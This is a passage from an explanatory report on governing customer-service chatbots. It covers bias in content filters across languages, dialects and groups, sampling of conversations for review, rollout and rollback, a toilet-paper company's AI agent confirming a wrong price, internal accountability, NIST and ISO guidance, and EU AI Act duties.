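The researchers chose hard cases. The harmless texts looked like hate, for instance because they quoted an insult to condemn it, and the hateful ones contained no slurs or swearing. A filter would do far better on replies about phone bills. Qwen3Guard's makers also designed it to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech. The differences between languages are harder to explain in these ways. A company that chose Qwen3Guard for its English results would unknowingly give its Arabic-speaking customers much less protection.

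Some commercial filters have the same weakness. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a filter built for Singapore, reports results on 391 test messages that native speakers wrote in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Microsoft's filter correctly classified 81% of the Chinese messages, 71% of the Malay and 67% of the Tamil. The figures for OpenAI's filter were 54%, 40% and 36%.

A filter's accuracy can also depend on dialect, though filters don't all err in the same direction. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a model to rewrite image requests in five English dialects. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless requests in standard American English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English, but only 8% in Jamaican English. In standard English, OpenAI's filter hardly ever flagged harmless requests and caught 30% of the harmful ones. In Jamaican English,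 it caught 25% of the harmful ones. A company whose chatbot always writes standard English will have this problem mainly if it also filters what customers type.

Whether a model recognises a sentence as hateful can also depend on which group the sentence is about. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four current models sentences that differed only in the group. One model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often. In their explanations, these models tended to call an attack on "women like you" personal dislike, but recognised the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Telling the models that sex is a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

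Filters also block harmless speech by and about minorities. *Lost in Moderation* reports that in 2024 Google's filter flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half were harmless. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial services and found that they wrongly flagged text about most identity groups more often than other text. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The filters tended to treat disability as a sign of self-harm and gay or transgender subjects as sexual. They made fewer of these mistakes on AI-written text than on people's posts, which is mildly encouraging for a company that filters its own chatbot.

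Newer models may no longer flag text just because it names a group. In Wang and Song's full set of test sentences, false alarms were more common for some groups than for others, largely because the set included reclaimed slurs for only some groups. The differences mostly disappeared when only the group's name changed. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested older systems on 300 posts containing such slurs, which members of the communities concerned had already labelled. The filter WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. ShieldGemma, another filter, takes its rules in plain English, so the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language was allowed. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it had become more lenient in general but no better at telling the two apart.

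Few phone companies' chatbots will use reclaimed slurs, but their customers might. If a filter ends a conversation because a gay customer uses one to describe himself, the company has insulted him. It's safer to have the filter block offensive messages from the chatbot but only flag the customer's to staff.

A filter's overall score doesn't show which kinds of mistakes it makes. In tests on Arabic, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that models with similar scores could fail in opposite ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra could mistake religious discussion of modesty for sexism, while smaller models trained for the task could miss real sexism. Before choosing a filter, a company should therefore test it on harmless and offensive replies in every language the company serves, and about every group its customers belong to.

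Those tests need enough cases in each language to distinguish real differences from chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a filter is wrong 10% of the time in each of ten languages, and the company tests 100 cases in each, the measured error rates for the best and worst languages will differ by about nine percentage points by chance alone. With about 200 cases per language, the company has an 80% chance of detecting one language where the error rate is ten points higher than in the others. It needs about 200 inoffensive cases per language to measure false alarms and about 200 offensive ones to measure misses.

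### Which conversations should people read?

The company can learn from the reply the widow received only if it logged the exchange. The log should include her messages, everything the software gave the model, the reply, the filter's score and the version of each part of the system. Storage is cheap, but the log contains details of her bereavement and her account, so the company has to restrict who can read it and delete it after a fixed time.

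Reviewers can't read all of the million conversations in the example. If they read 1,000 at random, they have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the 100 offensive replies. If they read 1,000 of the flagged ones, they can expect to find nine. Rare failures therefore need targeted sampling. But reviewers also need to read some random conversations, because the flagged ones won't show them what the filter misses.

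Pinterest combines the two methods to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company selects items at random but gives those with more views and higher risk scores a better chance. Every item has some chance of selection, however low its score. In three policy areas, this approach found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of items checked.

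The company then has to undo the tilt, or its platform will look far worse than it is. It does this by giving more weight to violations it was unlikely to select:

estimated number of offensive replies = sum of 1 / (chance of selection), over every offensive reply found

Suppose the phone company reads one in ten flagged replies and one in 1,000 of the others, about 2,000 replies in all. If it finds nine offensive replies among the flagged ones, it would estimate that 90 flagged replies are offensive. Finding a single offensive reply among the others would add 1,000 to the estimated total.

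The company will usually find no offensive replies among the 990 unflagged ones it samples. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with the filter having missed about 3,000 offensive replies, even though the true number is five. Sampling therefore can't confirm that the filter catches 95% of offensive replies. The company has to test the filter on replies already known to be offensive, as it did with its automated scorer before launch.

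Reviewers needn't choose which conversations to read by the filter's score alone. They could also read extra conversations about death or debt, those in less common languages, and those from the first days after an update. They should also look at chats where the customer replied angrily or stopped replying.

A button for reporting a reply can expose failures that the filter and the reviewers both missed. The button is easy to add, but somebody has to answer the reports. Reports are also a poor measure of how often a chatbot offends. A widow who reads a joke about her husband may close the window without reporting it. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, according to Dobi and colleagues. People who never use the chatbot also need somewhere to complain, because an advert can demean somebody who isn't a customer.

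### Small launches and quick exits

A gradual rollout limits how many people a new fault can reach. Anyone on Twitter could talk to Microsoft's Tay from the start, and Rivas and colleagues report that it posted more than 96,000 tweets in its first 16 hours.

Suppose the phone company has 10,000 conversations a day, and an update makes the chatbot offend in one of every 500. If everyone gets the update at once, it will offend about 20 customers on the first day. If a tenth of customers get it, it will offend about two, and there is still an 86% chance of at least one offensive reply that day. If only a hundredth get it, the chance falls to 18%, so a very small trial has to run for longer. A gradual rollout slows the launch and requires the company to run two versions for a while, and it helps only if someone reads the early conversations closely.

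Rollback, which means returning to the previous version, is usually the quickest repair after a bad update. The company must have saved the old system prompt, data and filter settings as well as the name of the model, and the provider may have since withdrawn that model. An old version can also bring back old problems. xAI said that Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 began when an update attached an outdated set of instructions. A company should practise a rollback before it needs one, and run its tests on the restored version.

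Sometimes the company doesn't know which change caused the fault and has to switch the chatbot off, but it can limit this to part of the service. DPD disabled only the AI part of its chat. A phone company could send questions about deaths to staff and let the chatbot keep explaining bills.

Shutting down a chatbot is only practical if somebody can take over its work. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped responding, Claude for nearly three hours, according to ITWeb's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026). The article comes from Backspace, which sells telephone services and so has a commercial interest in companies continuing to take calls. Still, a company that can't cope with a three-hour outage will hesitate to turn off a chatbot that is insulting people. It should arrange cover in advance and decide who may order a shutdown.

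### A wrong price for toilet paper

Who Gives A Crap, an Australian company that sells toilet paper by subscription, had to do this in July 2026 after its AI agent sent a customer a message that was false but not offensive. The company's response would also suit an offensive message.

The company had emailed subscribers about a price rise of "a few dollars". One customer's email said the price would go from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, which would have more than doubled the cost of each roll. The customer wrote back to check, and the AI agent confirmed the wrong price. The correct price was $69.50 for the same 48 rolls, according to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*. The company switched off the agent once it learned of the error, and sent the customer a correction. It said it had found and fixed the root cause. Mitchell adds that the company was still considering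 what part AI should play in its customer support.

That order is sensible because the agent can't mislead anyone else while staff investigate. The company's public account doesn't include the root cause. A typo explains the email but not the agent's reply. The agent may have copied the price from the email without looking it up, or looked it up in a database that was also wrong. A complete log would show which happened, and therefore whether the company needs to fix the agent or the data.

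An incident record should preserve these details while people can still find them. For Who Gives A Crap, it might begin like this:

| What to record | In this case |
|---|---|
| The exact output | A confirmation of 24 rolls for $69.50, with an apology for "unclear messaging" |
| Everything the model received | The customer's question, and possibly the faulty email |
| Versions of the model, instructions, data and filter | Not public |
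| Who noticed, when and how | A customer queried the price; the time is not public |
| How many people were affected | One known customer; staff should search the log for others |
| What the company did, and when | Switched off the agent, then sent a correction |
| The cause, and the evidence for it | A typo in the email; the agent's part is not public |
| The new test | A customer questions a wrong price in a company email, then disputes the answer |

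If the output was offensive, the record should also include the complaint in the person's own words, because a reviewer who sees only the output may not know what was wrong with it. The record should show whether the filter flagged the output, since a filter that missed it needs its own test.

The new test should cover more than the original question. According to CXM, companies often check whether an agent's first answer is right, but less often check what it does when a customer disagrees. The agent should look up the price again, and pass the customer to a person if it can't. Staff should remove the customer's personal details, write several versions of the conversation and run each one many times. They should close the incident only when the repaired agent passes.

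Some of those versions should cover a more painful subject than toilet paper. For the phone company, a marketing email might welcome the widow's dead husband to his new plan. If she asked whether this was a mistake, an agent with the same fault would apologise for the unclear messaging and confirm that his plan starts on Monday.

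## Who in the company should answer for the system, and to whom?

One named manager should be responsible for everything a company's chatbot tells customers, and should have the power to delay, change or stop the chatbot. That manager should answer to a senior executive, and the executive to the board. Customers also need a name or an address to complain to. Without one, they will have to go to a regulator or a court to get an explanation.

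### How responsibility gets lost

Suppose a chain of baby shops in Ireland launches a chatbot called Poppy. Marketing gives it a cheerful personality and has it congratulate new parents. Customer service writes the rules for returns, engineers connect the chatbot to the order records, and a lawyer checks the disclaimer. An outside software firm builds the system for the chain, using a model from a large AI developer.

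Then a woman whose baby was stillborn asks to return a cot. The order record contains her due date, which has passed, so Poppy congratulates her and asks whether the little one would prefer another colour.

Every team could truthfully say it had done its job. Marketing wrote the congratulations for people buying cots and never saw the returns rules. Customer service has talked to bereaved parents for years but didn't know that Poppy could read due dates. The engineers knew, but they don't talk to customers. The lawyer approved a warning that Poppy can make mistakes, and the AI developer has never heard of Poppy.

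Involving more teams doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each of five teams has only a 20% chance of testing how Poppy handles a bereavement, because each expects another team to do it. The chance that nobody tests it is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If one person knows it is their job and remembers nine times out of ten, the chance falls to 10%.

Woolworths may have had a gap of this kind with its chatbot, Olive. If the company's account is right, an employee wrote the lines about birthdays years before callers complained, and apparently nobody had to approve them again. Uri Gal concludes in the University of Sydney article that putting AI in front of customers is "not a set-and-forget exercise", and his point applies to old scripts as much as to new models.

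### Who decides what at the baby shops

The chain could prevent most of this by writing down who makes each decision before anyone builds Poppy.

| Stage | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Which subjects Poppy handles and which go to staff | Head of customer service |
| Design | Poppy's personality, instructions and stock phrases | Head of customer service, from marketing's drafts |
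| Before testing | The results Poppy needs in order to launch | Operations director, in writing |
| Launch | Whether to go ahead | Operations director, after seeing the results |
| Small changes | Whether a new phrase or instruction goes live | Head of customer service |
| A new model | Whether to switch, after a full set of tests | Operations director |
| Emergency | Whether to switch Poppy off | Whoever is supervising the shift |
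| Restart | Whether to switch it back on | Head of customer service |
| Every three months | Whether to keep, limit or retire Poppy | The board |

The head of customer service is responsible for Poppy because she hears the complaints and manages the people who take over when it is off. There is a good case for choosing an engineer instead, because a fault can come from code that a customer-service manager might not understand, as Grok's did in July 2025. To address this, the chain can have an engineer explain each change to her in plain language and let her refuse any change she can't follow.

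She also needs real power over the launch. In the loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, people gave a human team member more of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI. A manager who is responsible for Poppy on paper but can't delay its launch would be easy to blame and fire if something went wrong.

The release criteria should be specific enough that Poppy can fail them. One might require that in 200 different conversations about the death of a baby, Poppy transfers every customer to a person and congratulates none of them. The operations director, not the marketing director, decides whether Poppy has passed, because the marketing director has already booked adverts for launch day. If the operations director launches Poppy despite a failed test, he should sign a note giving his reasons and a date for the repair. The note won't protect customers, but he may think harder before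 signing it, and he can't later say that nobody told him about the failure.

The chain can require less approval for some changes than for others. One employee can correct a shop's opening hours, but a new joke needs a short test and approval from the head of customer service. The software should enforce this by rejecting any change to Poppy's instructions that only one person has approved. xAI blamed an unauthorised change for Grok's posts about "white genocide" in May 2025, which suggests that a written rule isn't enough. Approvals should also expire, perhaps after a year, so that somebody has to reread the old jokes.

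The shift supervisor needs permission to switch Poppy off without calling anyone. Suppose a night without Poppy costs €800 in overtime, and leaving a serious fault running until morning costs €20,000 in apologies, refunds and lost customers. The supervisor should switch it off whenever the chance that the fault is real exceeds 800 / 20,000, or 4%. A supervisor who follows this rule will often be wrong, and managers have to accept these false alarms, because if they complain about the first one, the next supervisor will wait until morning.

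Before marketing settles on a personality, the chain should pay a bereavement charity and a few parents to read sample conversations. They may raise something nobody at the company has considered, such as an automatic message six weeks later asking for a review of the cot. They would only advise, but the head of customer service should write down their advice and give her reasons wherever she doesn't follow it.

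The board needs a report that discloses failures, even when they could embarrass someone. It should include the number of conversations staff sampled, the offensive replies they found, how long each fault lasted, and every launch or change that went ahead despite a failed test. It should also include a few complete conversations, because a director will learn more from reading an offensive exchange than from a chart showing that 99.8% of replies were acceptable.

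Everyone in the table works for the chain and has some reason to want Poppy to succeed, unlike an outside tester who spends two days trying to make it say something cruel. The chain should have that tester report to the board as well as to the head of customer service, who could otherwise keep a bad result to herself.

### What NIST and ISO recommend

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) gives American companies voluntary guidance. It divides the work into four functions, which are roughly to assign responsibilities (govern), work out what could go wrong (map), test for it (measure) and deal with what the company finds (manage).

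NIST also has a profile that applies the framework to generative AI, and it includes much of the baby chain's plan. The profile lists offensive output as a factor in deciding how risky a system is. It suggests minimum standards for a go or no-go decision, input from affected communities about unacceptable uses, documented roles, and a way to deactivate the system. It also suggests deciding who handles failures in a supplier's AI and rehearsing the response, steps that a chain relying on an outside software firm could easily forget.

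The profile names senior leadership, legal staff and compliance staff as possible overseers, but leaves the company to make the hardest choice, which is who has the final say when they disagree with marketing. It also links its suggested plan for halting a system to weapons information, security and misinformation, but not to abusive content. The chain would have to decide for itself that congratulating a bereaved mother is a reason to halt the system.

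As of August 2026, NIST was revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House had told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The next version may therefore include less guidance on stereotypes or consulting minorities. A company that wants to keep following that guidance should write it into its own policy instead of citing the framework.

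ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. It is also voluntary, but a company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. According to ISO, it is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, including shops as well as software firms. DQS, a certification company, says that an organisation has to consider its stakeholders and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and that top management is responsible for the system. The baby chain's directors would struggle to get a certificate if they had left Poppy entirely to the software firm.

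A separate standard, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), sets rules for the auditors, who certify the company's management system. A certificate shows a customer that the company has a process for approving Poppy's personality, but not that anyone tactful has reviewed the personality itself.

### What EU law requires in December 2026

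An ordinary customer-service chatbot usually falls outside the strictest categories of the EU's AI Act. Among lawful systems, the heaviest duties apply to those with "high-risk" uses, which include employment decisions, education, credit, insurance, law enforcement and biometrics. The EU postponed most of those duties in July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley.

| Duty | Who has it | Position on 5 December 2026 |
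|---|---|---|
| Help staff to understand the AI they use | Providers and deployers | In force since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Providers | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks on AI-made text, images, audio and video | Providers | In force since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December for older systems |
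| Label deepfakes, and unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest | Deployers | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Assign competent overseers, monitor the system and keep logs | Deployers of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same, where AI is a safety component of a product such as a toy | Deployers of those systems | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

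*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the EU's reasons. The technical standards companies needed were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies.

Poppy's owner must know whether the chain is a provider or a deployer. In guidelines from July 2026, which don't bind the courts, the European Commission (2026) treats a company as a provider if it develops a chatbot, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The baby chain ordered Poppy from a software firm and gave it a name, so it is probably a provider and must make sure customers know Poppy is an AI. Breaking that rule can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

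If the chain had rented a finished chatbot and only changed its name, it would more likely be a deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that a company that rebrands somebody else's high-risk system counts as a provider under the Act. The Act has no matching rule for ordinary chatbots.

The European Commission says that a deployer is responsible for its decision to use a system and for how it uses it, including the outputs, even without technical control. A deployer therefore can't avoid responsibility by claiming not to understand the technology. The Commission also says that employees who follow the company's instructions are not deployers. For an ordinary chatbot, then, the law holds the company responsible and lets it choose who answers for the system internally.

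Under the Act, a company that commissions an advert but has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer. Oddly, this means a shop that stays out of the agency's choices has fewer duties than one that supervises them closely. Customers offended by the advert are unlikely to make that distinction, so somebody at the shop should still approve the finished picture.

None of the duties in the table forbids a tactless reply. Poppy could correctly introduce itself as an AI and then congratulate the bereaved mother. The staff-training duty comes closest to the problem, because companies have to consider the people they use the AI on. For a baby shop, that should include parents who have lost a child. But this duty is weaker than it was, because companies no longer have to ensure, as far as they can, that staff understand AI well enough. They have to take measures to support that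 understanding, but needn't guarantee any particular level.

The postponed rules for high-risk systems are a better model for Poppy than the ones in force. Under Article 26, a deployer will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, suspend a system it has reason to think is dangerous, and keep logs for at least six months. A shop can do the same voluntarily.

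The chain should also write down why it thinks Poppy isn't high-risk. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that "It is just a chatbot" is not a legal analysis. If human resources later uses the same software to rank job applicants, that use will probably be high-risk, and the old note will show that nobody had assessed the new use.

### Does any of this work?

Companies seem to have fewer controls than the guidance recommends. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed everything it produced before use. A similar share said employees checked a fifth of it or less. Among respondents at companies using AI of any kind, 28% said the chief executive oversaw its governance and 17% said the board did. McKinsey sells advice on the subject, and the figures are more than two years old, so they are a rough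 guide to current practice.

Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, compared what four AI developers promised with what they disclosed about their conduct. They read the websites of Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, searched the technical reports of all but xAI, and asked each company's chatbot about training. Google and OpenAI wrote a good deal about responsibility or safety. But on their websites, none of the four companies said who on the staff, in management or on the board was accountable, or explained how its commitments shaped its chatbot's design.

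The study's most useful finding is that a customer insulted by one of these chatbots can't tell from the website who has to explain it. Someone inside the company may still have that responsibility. Google's technical report mentions a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews early assessments of new models, so at least one of the four companies had a body with some of it.

The rest of the study is weaker evidence. Words related to responsible AI made up 391 of about 97,900 words in the technical reports, or 0.4%, but the count depends heavily on which words were included. More than half of DeepSeek's 65 hits were for forms of "open", and the search for "accountability" also counted "account". Asking a chatbot how its developer trained it reveals even less, since it may give a plausible answer even if it is false. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge this problem, but think the answers still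 reflect what the developers prioritised. All four companies also develop AI, so a shop that buys its chatbot might behave better or worse.

Neither the survey nor the comparison shows whether a company with a named owner offends fewer people. Counting recorded incidents could give the wrong answer. Suppose a chatbot sends 40 offensive replies a month and the company hears about two of them. The company then appoints an owner, who cuts the number to 20, and the owner's staff find ten of those. Recorded incidents have risen fivefold, although the real number has halved. A fair test would compare random samples of conversations from before and after the change, scored in the same way. A group with several brands could appoint owners one brand at a time and use the brands still without one for comparison.

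Surgery has better evidence on whether written procedures prevent mistakes, and it is mixed. In 2009 a team including the surgeon Atul Gawande reported on eight hospitals that had introduced a checklist for operating teams to read through aloud. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. A later study covered 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the province had begun requiring reports on checklist use. Deaths were 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could be chance, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. Ontario's death rate was lower to begin with, so there was less to gain. Some teams may also have ticked the boxes without going through the list aloud.

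### Paperwork, rubber stamps and small firms

The same could happen with a certificate. A company might write an excellent policy for approving chatbot personalities, follow it exactly and still approve a horrible personality. Certifiers also have a commercial interest, since companies pay them for the audit. BSI says more than 100 organisations are working with it towards ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and it promotes the certificate as credible evidence that strengthens clients' confidence.

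This is a good reason not to treat a certificate as proof of a decent chatbot, but it doesn't justify abandoning audits. An auditor can check more than the policy by picking 20 changes to Poppy's instructions at random and asking for the approval and test results for each. If one change in ten went live without approval, the auditor has an 88% chance of finding at least one unapproved change. The chain can ask for this check whether or not it wants a certificate.

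Internal review can become a formality too. The IAPP describes teams that point to an organisation chart and assume it proves human oversight. A manager who has 40 changes to approve before lunch will probably approve them all without checking each one carefully.

In the EU, AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, so the EU has had to define what counts as review. The European Commission expects a reviewer with relevant knowledge to examine the substance, and doesn't count a spelling check. A company could apply that definition to its chatbot's phrases and also record how often the reviewer rejects something. If the head of customer service has approved 300 of marketing's drafts in a row, she may have stopped reading them.

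Requiring approval can also delay repairs. If Poppy's congratulations are upsetting people, nobody should have to wait for a meeting to delete them. The chain can let any supervisor remove a phrase at once and require approval only for its replacement.

The strongest complaint comes from small firms, which can't afford an outside tester, a risk committee and a certificate. Regulators and standards bodies partly accept this. NIST recommends independent evaluations in proportion to the risk, and says that not every suggestion applies to every organisation. The EU's July amendments gave slightly larger companies some of the paperwork relief previously limited to small and medium-sized ones. But risk doesn't depend only on a company's size, since one joke from a small undertaker's chatbot can do more harm than many from a large stationery shop's.

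A florist with three employees doesn't need a table of nine decisions. The owner can have the chatbot pass every funeral order to a person, spend an afternoon trying to make it say something offensive, and read some of its conversations each week. She should put her own name and phone number on the chat page. At least one employee also needs to know how to switch the chatbot off when the owner is on holiday.
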